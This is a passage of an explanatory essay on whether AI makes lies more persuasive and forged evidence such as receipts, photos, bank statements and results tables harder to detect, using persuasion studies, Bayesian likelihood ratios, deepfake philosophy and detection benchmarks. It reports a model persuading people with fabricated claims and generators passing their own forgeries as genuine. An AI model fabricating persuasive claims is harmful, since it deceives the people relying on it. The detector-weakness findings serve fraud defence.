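To test whether this mattered, the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the debaters, whom the researchers had coached in the meantime. Participants found this slower version more humanlike, but they rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Both ratings fell by about 12 points. Ratings for how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell by about half as much.

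AI seems to have persuaded people mostly through factual claims. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. AI also used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so its advantage didn't come from sounding more certain. However, the constraint changed speed, length and warmth as well as the number of claims, so manner may also have had some effect.

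The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". In one of the 2025 experiments, the researchers explicitly told a model to use fabricated information, and it persuaded people no better than one told to use facts. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

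These results support premise 2 as far as tone is concerned, but they also raise a problem for the argument's conclusion, because the premises leave out the quantity of detail a liar can supply. A checkable claim in a chat is only another assertion, not a document or a recording, and a liar who can produce 37 plausible assertions in 15 minutes may not need to forge anything.

Quantity may work less well for an ordinary lie. The participants were giving opinions on policy and lost nothing if a claim was wrong, whereas Ines can check whether the hotel has a terrace, and every extra detail gives her something else to check. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later. That would matter little to Martin, who needs Ines to believe him only until the company pays.

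In another experiment in the 2026 series, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. The effects of information and manner are harder to separate here, because participants rated AI higher on everything, including empathy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who have been persuaded may simply rate their partner highly on every measure.

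### When a machine judges the liar

Companies may want to use AI to detect lies instead. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which gemini-1.5-flash, a Google model long since surpassed by newer ones, judged whether people were lying. The studies varied the length and type of recording, the share of lies and the persona assigned to the model. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, on people talking about their feelings toward friends. Michigan State University (2025), where Markowitz works, counts over 19,000 AI participants, but all were the same model in different roles.

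The model made the opposite mistake from people. According to TUN's *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI in Detecting Human Deception*, it correctly judged 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, so it called about 80% of the honest statements lies. A liar who behaved exactly like an honest person would lower his chance of being flagged by only about five points. Ines would learn almost nothing from such a flag, since most of her honest colleagues would get one too.

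A newer model might detect differences in behavior that both people and gemini-1.5-flash miss. The nine-point ceiling would not apply to such a model, and hiding those differences would help a liar more against it than against human judges.

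## What happens to the weight of evidence when forgery becomes cheap?

A receipt helps Ines judge a claim only if honest travelers are more likely to have one than dishonest travelers are. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, Ines should multiply the odds she gave the claim beforehand by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely either way, so it should not change her opinion.

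### A receipt in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Nine in ten hotel claims are true, so the odds in favor of a claim are 9 to 1 before Ines sees a receipt. An honest traveler produces a receipt 95% of the time and has lost it otherwise. When forging is hard, a dishonest traveler produces one only 5% of the time. An honest traveler is then 19 times as likely as a dishonest one to produce a receipt, so a receipt raises the odds to 171 to 1. Once forging is easy, a dishonest traveler produces a receipt 60% of the time. An honest traveler is then only about 1.6 times as likely to produce one, and a receipt raises the odds to about 14 to 1.

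| | Forging is hard | Forging is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a receipt | 19 | 1.6 |
| False claims among those with a receipt | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| False claims among those without a receipt | 68% | 47% |
| Share of lies that a missing receipt exposes | 95% | 40% |

The 6.6% is still low mostly because most travelers are honest. Ines would expect 10% of claims to be false without looking at any receipts, so she now learns little about a traveler from seeing a receipt.

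The 60% counts only forgeries that get past Ines's inspection, so it would fall if she or her software could spot more of them. The example also keeps the share of false claims at one in ten, which may be too low. Harris (2022) points out in *Real Fakes* that fakes make lying less risky, because the liar is less likely to be exposed. If easy forgery tempted more travelers to lie and two claims in ten were false, nearly 14% of the claims with receipts would be false.

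Honest travelers lose too, because their genuine receipts carry the same reduced weight as forged ones. The loss is largest for people who already face suspicion, because their word counts for little and they most need strong evidence. Suppose Nadia is honest but has a bad reputation, so her colleague Ines sees only a 50% chance that she is telling the truth. A receipt used to raise that chance to 95%, but now it raises it to 61%. In a more serious case, Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality have let Black Americans confront a public that disbelieved them.

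Honest travelers without a receipt benefit slightly when many liars forge receipts. A missing receipt is then weaker evidence of lying, so the chance that a traveler without one is honest rises from 32% to 53%.

These figures describe what Ines should believe, but she may not have heard that forging is now easy. If so, she will keep treating receipts as though the ratio were 19, and the company will reimburse more false claims than she expects. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, calls fact-checking the gold standard for judging whether information is accurate, but the truth-default gives Ines no reason to start checking. The company bears the losses from easy forgery until she learns of it, after which honest travelers bear some of them too.

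### Do the forgeries have to exist?

Harris concludes that how much a receipt counts as evidence depends on how likely fakes are to exist in a given setting. A receipt can count for less even before people really forge receipts. If a currency were very easy to counterfeit, a banknote's appearance would be weak evidence that it was genuine, even if hardly anyone had counterfeited it yet. But the mere possibility of forgery isn't enough, since skilled people could always fake photographs, and photographs were still good evidence.

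Harris's answer fits the likelihood ratio well. The denominator is the probability that the evidence would appear if the claim were false, which depends on how easy it is to forge and whether anyone would bother. Harris compares a video of a politician using a slur with one of the same politician uttering a platitude. Software can fake both equally well, but the slur is much more tempting to fake, so that video loses more weight. Similarly, widespread forgery of hotel receipts gives little reason to doubt bank statements.

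*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* draws a stricter conclusion from the theory that knowledge requires a safe belief, meaning one that could not easily have been wrong. Someone who watches a genuine video and forms a true belief may still lack knowledge if a convincing fake could easily have appeared in its place. Ines can pay a claim without knowledge in this strict sense, but she needs to know how often she will be wrong and what each mistake costs.

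### Forgery as a game

The receipt example takes as given how often dishonest travelers forge. Economists study games in which a sender knows the truth and wants a receiver to make a certain decision. The sender chooses what to show, the receiver allows for the sender's motives, and the weight of the evidence depends on both.

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study evidence that can't be forged. A seller knows how good his product is and can either prove it or keep quiet. Sellers of the best products show their proof. Buyers then assume that silent sellers have something worse, so sellers of the next-best products show theirs too, and this continues down to the worst. Buyers therefore learn the quality of every product. This result requires that showing proof costs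 nothing, that buyers know the seller has proof, and that every seller wants buyers to think as highly of the product as possible.

Under those conditions, a missing receipt would amount to a confession. But honest travelers sometimes lose receipts, and Ronald Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that silence becomes ambiguous when the receiver can't be sure the sender has any proof. Senders with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for those who have nothing to show.

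*Strategic Information Transmission*, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), covers the opposite case, which economists call cheap talk, where messages are free to send and prove nothing. In its main example, the sender knows a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action that matches the number, but the sender wants the action to exceed it by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the sender can at best convey whether the number is above or below 0.3. If it is 0.25 or more, he can convey nothing. Cheap talk therefore conveys information only when the two sides want roughly the same thing. Every traveler wants the £140, whether or not he slept in Leeds. If receipts cost nothing to make and carried no risk, honest and dishonest travelers would all submit one, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.

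The weight of a receipt stays at 1.6 in the example because four in ten dishonest travelers still have none to show. Conscience or the fear of dismissal may be holding them back. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Navin Kartik, 2009) includes such deterrents in a game where a sender wants to seem better than he is. Nearly all senders exaggerate, and the receiver expects this and discounts their claims. She can still work out the truth about some of them, but those near the top all make the highest claim available, so she can't tell them apart. She learns more or less depending on how strongly senders are deterred from lying. The model connects the two earlier results, since it gives cheap talk when nothing deters lying and something close to provable disclosure when the deterrent is extremely strong.

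Kartik's result implies that honest people can lose out. Suppose drivers usually add a tenth to their mileage claims, and the company reduces every claim to compensate. A driver who reports the exact distance will then be reimbursed too little.

A receiver can also respond to forgery by changing the test. In *Test Design Under Falsification*, Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta (2022) studied how to design a test whose taker can secretly falsify the input, at a cost. They assume that the designer commits to the test in advance and that the taker always wants to pass. The best test sets a higher standard than the receiver needs, but gives people who fall short some chance of approval so that they have less reason to falsify. Some people who deserve to pass will also falsify, because the standard is above their true level.

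The employees who used AI to recreate receipts they had lost did something similar. If every honest traveler in the example replaced lost receipts this way, the ratio would rise from 1.58 to 1.67, and only liars would be left without a receipt. Ines would learn a little more from receipts because honest people were forging them, but she would also have a rule that punished any honest traveler who lost a receipt and refused to forge a replacement.

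### Do recordings have a special status?

Philosophers who write about deepfakes disagree about how cheap forgery affects recordings. Rini thinks recordings could lose a special status that lets them settle disputes. Others think recordings lose some of their weight as evidence, as the receipt does.

Rini argues that recordings can act as a backstop for testimony because they give us something close to seeing or hearing the event ourselves, whereas a painting or a spoken report depends on somebody's skill and honesty. She describes looking at Leo von Klenze's painting of a Sicilian temple she had visited and feeling that something was wrong. A photograph confirmed her memory by showing that Klenze had painted the temple from an angle that doesn't exist. The photograph could correct the painting because it didn't depend on Klenze's choices.

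The third premise is a prediction. Politicians will dispute recordings in public, experts will disagree about lip movements and blinks, and people will learn that any recording may be fake. They will then treat a recording as just another person's testimony. Rini concludes from this that people will no longer be able to use recordings to correct testimony, and that speakers will take less care with the truth.

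One objection is that Photoshop has existed for decades without this happening. Rini replies partly that people who doubted a photograph could fall back on video. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), she said that "we're falling down one ledge at a time" and that she wasn't sure there was another ledge below video, though she suggested 3D video might be one as long as it stayed hard and expensive to make.

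Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, reaches a gloomy conclusion without Rini's second premise. He measures how much information a video carries by comparing how likely the video is to exist if the event happened with how likely it is to exist if the event didn't. Deepfakes raise the second probability, so even genuine videos carry less information. Harris illustrates this with Fallis's example of the coral snake, whose colored bands signal to predators that it is venomous. The bands carry less information where harmless king snakes have similar ones. This is the receipt calculation applied to video, and it doesn't require recordings to resemble perception.

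Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes may produce more false alarms but doubt that the damage is serious. They draw on biologists' work on animal signals, which usually stay reliable despite mimics. Animals may share an interest in honesty, as parent birds and their chicks do. Some signals are physically hard to fake or not worth faking, and some animals punish cheats. Even mimics depend on the signal's reliability, because predators that learn to ignore the colored bands of venomous snakes will also eat the harmless snakes that mimic them.

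The harm a mistake does also matters. If a few fake flowers eat the insects that visit them, insects may soon avoid every flower of that kind. If the fakes only waste the insects' time, they can do better by continuing to visit, even when fakes outnumber real flowers. Ines is closer to the second case. When 6.6% of the claims with receipts are false, paying them all unchecked costs the company an average of about £9 per claim. If calling the hotel takes more than £9 worth of her time, she loses less by paying, at least until more people notice that nobody calls. For a £50,000 insurance claim with the same odds, the expected loss would be about £3,300, so the insurer should call.

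Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, attacks Rini's second premise. He thinks she offers a false choice between seeing for oneself and trusting one particular person. People who read a thermometer rely instead on a practice of designing, making and maintaining thermometers, in which others can hold the makers to standards. Recordings work the same way, in his view. We trust news photographs because photographers who doctor them break a professional norm and face punishment. Recordings never had a special status, so deepfakes don't take one away, but they do violate such norms and so make recordings somewhat less reliable.

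Habgood-Coote also uses history to argue against the claim that deepfakes are new. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later, Eugène Appert faked scenes from the Paris Commune by pasting the heads of real revolutionaries onto photographs of posed actors, and sold them as prints and postcards. American newspapers routinely altered photographs in the 1880s and 1890s. Trust grew later, when news photographers built a professional identity around not faking. Habgood-Coote argues that if widespread fakery were enough to destroy the value of recordings, it would have done so long ago.

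His historical argument against a sudden collapse is strong, but part of his case is out of date. He described the deepfakes of 2022 as mostly unconvincing and hard to produce, requiring large sets of images, technical knowledge and often a skilled impersonator. Free tools can now produce a convincing receipt in seconds. The norms in his history also formed slowly, and among professionals who had reputations to protect. A newspaper photographer who fakes a picture can lose his career, and Martin can lose his job, but a stranger who sends one forged document to an insurer may have no reputation to lose.

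The dispute over perception hardly matters for receipts. A receipt has always been the hotel's written statement that the traveler stayed there, not a way of seeing him there. Fallis's account of how forgery reduces the information evidence carries therefore covers what happens to receipts.

The debate over recordings continues. The subtitle of Gavin Wilde's 2025 paper *Pyrite or Panic?* refers to an "institutional backstop". *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) discusses what can be learned from earlier changes in audiovisual technology.

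### Dismissing genuine evidence

Evidence against a liar loses weight in the same way. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who named the liar's dividend, expected it to grow as the public learned more about fakes. *Do content warnings help people spot a deepfake* similarly argues that viewers will rationally trust all online videos less, including authentic ones, as they learn what deepfakes can do.

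A claim that evidence is fake is still convincing only if someone plausibly had a reason to forge it. When Lucy tells John that the party photograph is AI-made, he will wonder who would fake it and why. Unless she has an enemy, the photograph keeps most of its weight. A politician, however, has many opponents with a reason to fake a damaging tape. Rini says that even she, no admirer of Donald Trump, would seriously doubt a recording of him colluding with Russian agents, because so many people would have a motive to fake one.

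People sometimes dismiss genuine recordings even when no liar has prompted them to. In 2018, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some of his opponents thought he was dead and called the video a fake. The video was probably genuine, according to Rini, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants learned about real politicians' scandals and then saw invented responses attributed to the politicians. Some responses falsely dismissed the story as misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by urging supporters to rally against the other side. Both kinds increased support for the politician and worked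 better than apologizing or saying nothing. They worked against written reports of a scandal but had little effect when participants saw video of it. They did not reduce general trust in the media.

The difference between text and video is what we would expect from the likelihood ratio when anyone could invent a written story but few people could fake a video. The experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, so they can't show whether video still protects against false denials. They also measured support for politicians, and a loyal voter may keep supporting a politician whose denial he doesn't believe.

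### Warning people about fakes

Telling people about forgery might make them more careful with fakes, or it might just make them doubt everything. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of Doubt* with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake illustrated news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another group watched a similar video about using the same tools for art, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw four genuine and four AI-made news items, each a headline with an image, and said whether each event had happened.

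People who had seen the disinformation video had 1.16 times the control group's odds of calling an item fake, a difference of roughly four percentage points when people call about half the items fake. The effect was about the same for genuine and fake news. The video did not improve people's ability to tell the two apart, which was barely better than chance in every group. The art video had a slightly smaller effect that was not statistically significant, but the two video groups did not differ significantly from each other.

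The evidence for increased disbelief is fairly weak. It comes from an analysis that counted each person's eight answers as separate observations, which can make a result look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues instead gave each person one score for the tendency to answer "fake", the groups did not differ significantly. The video also gave no advice on recognizing fakes, so better training might have more effect.

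Doubting everything a little more can be reasonable. If forgery has become easier, the likelihood ratio for each item is lower, so people should give genuine and fake items less weight until they can tell them apart. In this experiment, half the items were fake, and participants called 46% of all items genuine, close to the true share of 50%. But if people apply the same level of doubt to their ordinary news, most of which is accurate, they will reject far more true stories than false ones.

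The experiment also doesn't show how warnings affect people who aren't looking for fakes. All the participants had to say whether each event had happened, and that question alone may have been enough to make them suspend the truth-default.

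## Can people or software tell forged evidence from real?

Easy forgery weakens a receipt as evidence only to the extent that forgeries get past inspection. According to premise 4, they often get past both people and detection tools. Researchers test this by having people or software pick out forged items, usually from a mix of forged and genuine ones.

An inspector can look for surface flaws, such as a smeared letter or a shadow that falls the wrong way, or for errors of content, such as a bill whose items don't add up to its total. Surface flaws come from the software that made the forgery, so the next version may not produce them. Errors of content are in what the forgery claims, so even an image with no surface flaws can contain them.

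### Photographs

Insurers and online shops often settle small disputes by looking at a customer's photograph of a dented car or spoiled food. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether people and AI models can tell such photographs from synthetic ones. They collected 200 genuine photographs in ten categories and used six image generators to make a counterpart of each, producing 1,200 synthetic images. The researchers kept whatever image a generator produced, but a forger could make several and choose the best, so real forgeries may be harder to spot.

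The researchers recruited 136 adults without requiring forensic training. Each participant judged ten genuine and ten synthetic images as real, synthetic or unsure. Excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure", participants were right 64.8% of the time. They judged 34.6% of the synthetic images to be real and 35.8% of the genuine ones to be synthetic.

Four general-purpose AI models that accept images (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) judged all 1,400 images. None labeled a genuine photograph synthetic, but on average they identified 44.1% of the synthetic ones. Both people and models did far worse on images from some generators than from others.

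| Source of the image | Called synthetic by lay people | Called synthetic by AI models (average of four) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Genuine photographs | 35.8% | 0% |

Tan and colleagues describe people's results on Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max as indistinguishable from chance, which slightly understates how well people did. Participants called only 35.8% of the genuine photographs synthetic, whereas someone tossing a coin would call half of them synthetic. They were therefore somewhat more suspicious of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image than of genuine photographs. Averaging their accuracy on these two sets gives about 56%, close to the 54% that people achieve when they judge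 lies from behavior.

People were less accurate when they took longer to answer, probably because those images were more difficult. The fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds each and were right 72.0% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6% of the time. People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy, which rose from about 30% at level 2 of a seven-point scale to 82% at level 7. The AI models were less accurate when they reported higher confidence, and GPT-5.1 was right only 29% of the time when it reported complete certainty.

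Participants made the most false accusations about receipts. They rejected 51.3% of the genuine receipts and accepted 29.1% of the synthetic ones. They said they rejected genuine receipts because of creases, warped edges and badly aligned text, all of which are normal on thermal paper. If Ines judged receipts this way, she would accuse about half of her honest colleagues.

Some participants noticed errors in content that the models missed. One participant rejected a synthetic photograph of burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. All four models classified the image as real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1's explanation cited natural-looking textures and lighting.

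### What a "pass" is worth

A company might run every photograph through an AI model and trust the ones that pass. In this study, all the genuine photographs passed, but so did about 94% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A genuine photograph was therefore only about 1.06 times as likely to pass as one of those forgeries (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.94). Suppose, for illustration, that one photograph in ten is a forgery from that generator and the rest are genuine. After a pass, the chance that a photograph is forged falls from 10% to 9.5%.

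Across all six generators, the models missed 56% of the forgeries, so passing the check would lower the chance that an item is forged from 10% to 5.8%. But a forger can choose the generator, so the result for the one whose forgeries are hardest to detect is a better guide.

A flag gives the company more information than a pass, because the model flagged none of the 200 genuine photographs. But 200 photographs are too few to rule out false alarms. A model that wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of the 200. If that model caught 6% of forgeries, and one photograph in ten were forged, about 60% of the photographs it flagged would be genuine.

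Using several models helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images, whereas four models with the same average success but independent errors would all have missed about 10%. People's mistakes overlapped less with the models' mistakes. Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of the images, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both groups were mostly wrong on 15.2%, so a company that used both would still misjudge some images.

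The models' stated confidence added information to their verdicts. When Tan and colleagues combined the two, Gemini 3 Flash rated a synthetic image as more suspicious than a genuine one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. A company could therefore catch more forgeries by lowering the threshold for flagging an image, if it accepted some false alarms.

Three detectors designed to detect synthetic images did worse than the general models. The best caught 9.2% of the forgeries and the worst caught none. They used methods published between 2020 and 2023, before any of the six generators existed, so the test is weak evidence of how well the best current detectors perform.

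### Receipts made from scratch

Scam AI, a company that builds software for detecting forged documents, has produced several of the studies in this area. It stands to gain if businesses conclude that their staff can't spot forgeries, so the design of its tests matters.

*GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), whose corresponding author works at the company, tested people and five AI models on 935 AI-made receipts and 300 genuine ones. Thirty people judged about 100 images each. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.975 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of flagged receipts that are fake. Because three-quarters of the receipts were fake, a program that called every receipt fake would still have scored 0.86.

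Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the genuine receipts as fake. Grok 4 caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged 90.3% of the genuine receipts, and Llama 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes. People caught a moderate share of the fakes and rarely flagged genuine receipts, whereas Tan's participants rejected half of the genuine ones. How often people suspect genuine receipts evidently depends a lot on the images and on how researchers ask the question.

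Zhang and colleagues found that people saw a larger visual difference between real and fake receipts than any of the models did. The best models still classified the receipts more accurately than people did because they checked the arithmetic, which few people do when asked whether a receipt looks real. The image generator drew numbers as shapes without calculating them, so a subtotal might not match the items above it, or the tax might not match the stated rate.

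The test was probably easier than real cases would be. All the AI-made images were PNG files and all the genuine ones were JPEGs, so a detector could have relied partly on traces of the file format. Some fakes also had placeholder addresses such as "Anytown, USA".

A practitioner told ICAEW in late 2025 that he had yet to see an AI-made receipt "that would genuinely fool me". His experience suggests that many forgeries are still poor, but he would not know about any that had fooled him.

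### Altered documents

A forger can also change a few details in a genuine document. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports on *When the Forger Is the Judge*, another study by researchers from the detection company. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to alter totals, dates and transaction numbers in more than 3,000 receipts and forms. People identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing if they were choosing between a forgery and its original.

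GPT-Image-2 also classified its own forgeries as genuine nearly 85% of the time, according to ChannelNews. AFP found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both labelled a fabricated photograph of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as genuine, even though Gemini had produced it. Ines would therefore learn little by asking the program that may have made a receipt whether the receipt is real.

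Loan applications depend heavily on documents, because a lender may have to judge an applicant's bank statements and payslips before anyone confirms them. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), Ren, Shen and colleagues hired three freelancers with experience reviewing such documents. The researchers are employees of the detection company, according to the paper's ethics statement, but some are independent, according to a note on its first page.

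The researchers started with 47 genuine documents belonging to one person, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents changed the names, addresses and identifying numbers to create files for three invented applicants, but left all amounts, dates and balances unchanged. An earlier study by an overlapping team had shown that coding agents can make such edits to real financial PDFs. Each freelancer reviewed one applicant's files without knowing that anyone had altered them.

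In 132 judgments, they cleared the file 115 times, called it suspicious 15 times, and said they needed more information twice. Ren and colleagues then compared the reasons for every doubt with the genuine originals. Only 14 judgments (10.6%) were based on something the forgery had changed. All 14 involved numbers that didn't match, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement.

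No reviewer found an alteration by its appearance. The reviewers thought some transactions looked cropped and some backgrounds looked uneven, but the genuine statements had the same features. In three cases, they suspected only details that were also in the original, such as a zero balance.

Reviewers also often missed mismatches, which the editing software had introduced and the researchers had knowingly left in. They reported a genuine problem in nine of the 23 judgments on files that contradicted themselves, but in only five of the 78 where one file contradicted another. They reported none in the 31 files without a mismatch. A more careful forger would have removed the clues that led to all 14 discoveries, though the reviewers might then have found others.

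The study's main weakness is that it had no genuine files for comparison. The reviewers cleared 87% of the forgeries. If they would also clear 87% of genuine files, their approval is no evidence that a file is genuine. If they would clear 99%, their approval raises the odds that a file is genuine by only about 14%. The result also depends on a correction that changed 18 judgments from suspicious to clear after one reviewer reported having mislabeled some files. The reviewers were freelancers who each received $25 or $30 for checking more than 40 files. A lender's own staff might be more thorough, and they could also ask the bank.

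Identity documents may be harder to forge convincingly. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that several publicly available image generators imitated the look of an identity document but not its structural and forensic details. The paper concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that could survive expert examination. Ines is not a forensic expert, however, and an ordinary payslip or receipt has few such details to examine.

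Premise 3, that AI makes convincing evidence cheap to fabricate, therefore has stronger support for photographs, receipts and statements than for identity documents. None of these experiments measured the cost of a forgery, but the best generators produced images that passed as real without anyone selecting or improving them.

### Tables of invented results

A table in a scientific paper is evidence that somebody carried out an experiment. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) studied how to detect tables whose numbers an AI model has invented. They had GPT-4o write 976 fake papers on language technology, with tables of results, and compared them with 1,012 recent papers by people. Three doctoral students in computer science also judged 50 tables, half of them invented.

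The students scored an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.66. AUC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Three students are too few for a precise estimate, but they were clearly far from perfect.

The method in *TAB-AUDIT* compares a table's words with its numbers. A language model assigns a probability to each word or digit, given what comes before it, and perplexity summarizes how unexpected a sequence is to the model:

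perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A token is a short piece of text, here often a single digit. Huang and colleagues calculate the perplexity of the digits, subtract the perplexity of the headings and labels, and put the difference on a logarithmic scale. Invented tables tend to have conventional headings but numbers that are unusual for a table of that kind, so the difference is larger than in real tables.

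Simple statistics can also help identify invented numbers, which are often too tidy, with more repeated values, more columns that rise or fall steadily, and fewer decimal places. Real experiments give messier results. For example, one method may do better than another on three tests and worse on a fourth. Numbers in real tables also tend to be more consistent with each other, for instance when one column gives the difference between two others.

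The detector had learned from GPT-4o's output, and it caught 93.3% of papers by that model while wrongly flagging 5.4% of genuine ones. On papers by the newer GPT-5.2, it caught only 21.8% at the same rate of false alarms. A genuine paper was about 14 times as likely to pass as one by GPT-4o, but only 1.2 times as likely as one by GPT-5.2. A pass would therefore give an editor good reason to trust a paper if GPT-4o were the only threat, but hardly any once authors could use GPT-5.2.

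AUC fell much less, from 0.987 to 0.883, and looks good for both models. But it averages performance over all thresholds, including those at which the detector would flag many honest authors. An editor needs a threshold that flags few of them, and at that threshold a detector with a high AUC can still miss most fakes.

### Voices and faces

People also struggle with synthetic sound. According to Tan and colleagues, Frank and colleagues (2024) tested people in several countries on images, audio and text, and participants often did no better than chance at telling which items were AI-made. They tended to think that AI-made items came from people. If Ines got a call in a clone of the manager's voice, she would have less chance to study it than the participants had, because she would hear it once, over a phone line, and might have to answer on the spot.

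Detectors for manipulated faces may do much worse in practice than in academic tests. The company Scam AI collected 847 deepfakes made with eight face-swapping tools in real use, and reports that detectors' AUC was more than 30 percentage points lower on such material than in academic tests. A detector that scored 0.95 in an academic test would score below 0.65 in practice, about as well as the doctoral students did with tables. The reported drop needs independent confirmation, because it comes from Scam AI's description of its dataset and the company sells detectors.

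### Why detectors fail on new material

A detector usually learns by comparing many genuine and synthetic examples. It comes to rely on small statistical traces that particular generators leave in textures and fine detail. A new generator can leave different traces, or fewer of them, and the detector may mistake its images for genuine ones.

*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) says GPT-Image-2 images are hard to detect because they have cleaner textures and fewer low-level flaws than those of earlier generators. But a new generator need not defeat every detector, as the paper's own detector was right about 95.77% of a set of GPT-Image-2 images. Its developers think that success requires checking whether the layout and the parts of the scene make sense together, as well as looking for small flaws. However, they were testing their own product, and the benchmark images may differ from those a forger would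 submit.

The problem is worse with documents. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Baidu and several universities, tested nine existing detectors on AI-made and AI-altered documents. Half of the images in each test were genuine, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors' average scores ranged from 50.6% to 70.2%. On documents generated by GPT-Image-2, eight of the nine scored between 47.0% and 51.3%, and the other scored 74.2%.

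Fu and colleagues tested whether documents themselves make detection harder by using the same generators on photographs of documents and of ordinary scenes. Six detectors had an average AUC about seven points lower on the documents. Much of a page is blank paper, which carries few traces of the generator, and many detectors analyze only the center of an image. Most detectors did better when the researchers gave them the parts with the most text.

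Text also changed the scores that detectors gave to genuine pages. With one detector, the threshold that accepted 95% of genuine samples was 0.779 for areas without text and 0.214 for areas full of text. A company that used one threshold for all documents would make different mistakes on a dense bank statement than on a short receipt.

Training on documents helped. A detector that Fu and colleagues trained on documents and directed to the areas with the most text averaged 85.3%. But it scored only about 60% on documents produced or altered by Google's Nano Banana 2, and 50.0%, no better than guessing, when that generator altered documents that had never existed on paper. Many hotel invoices never exist on paper because hotels email them.

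JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail, which removes some of the traces that detectors need. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that many detectors fell to nearly 50% accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 95, a light setting. They therefore saved the synthetic images in their comparison of documents and ordinary scenes as JPEGs, so that detectors could not identify those images by their format. Photographing a printed page or a screen alters an image more than compression does, because the camera records a new set of pixels and adds its own blur and noise.

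Even a system that hides a watermark in a page beforehand can fail to locate alterations once the page is compressed. *VeriOrigin* (2026) reports that one such system had an F1 score of 0.955 for locating the altered part of an uncompressed page. The score fell to 0.319 after JPEG compression at quality 90 and to 0.139 at quality 70.

### Mistakes that better images don't remove

Compressing an image does not remove errors in its content. A wrong total can still be detected in a blurred photograph if the numbers are legible, and an AI model can check the sums on every receipt a company receives. This makes arithmetic a useful check today, but forgers can also make sure their totals are correct. Someone who changes only the name on a genuine bank statement, as happened in the loan study, keeps the bank's correct sums.

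A forger finds it harder to avoid contradicting facts outside the document. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) suggests that accountants compare a screenshot of a bank transfer with their ledger, and that lawyers compare the image of a contract with the signed original. One of Tan's participants had only an image, but checked it against everyday knowledge by asking "what drink costs that much?" A better image generator would not help Martin with that question, because he would need to know what the hotel in Leeds charges for a drink and whether Ines knows it too.

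## Has AI-made evidence deceived anyone yet?

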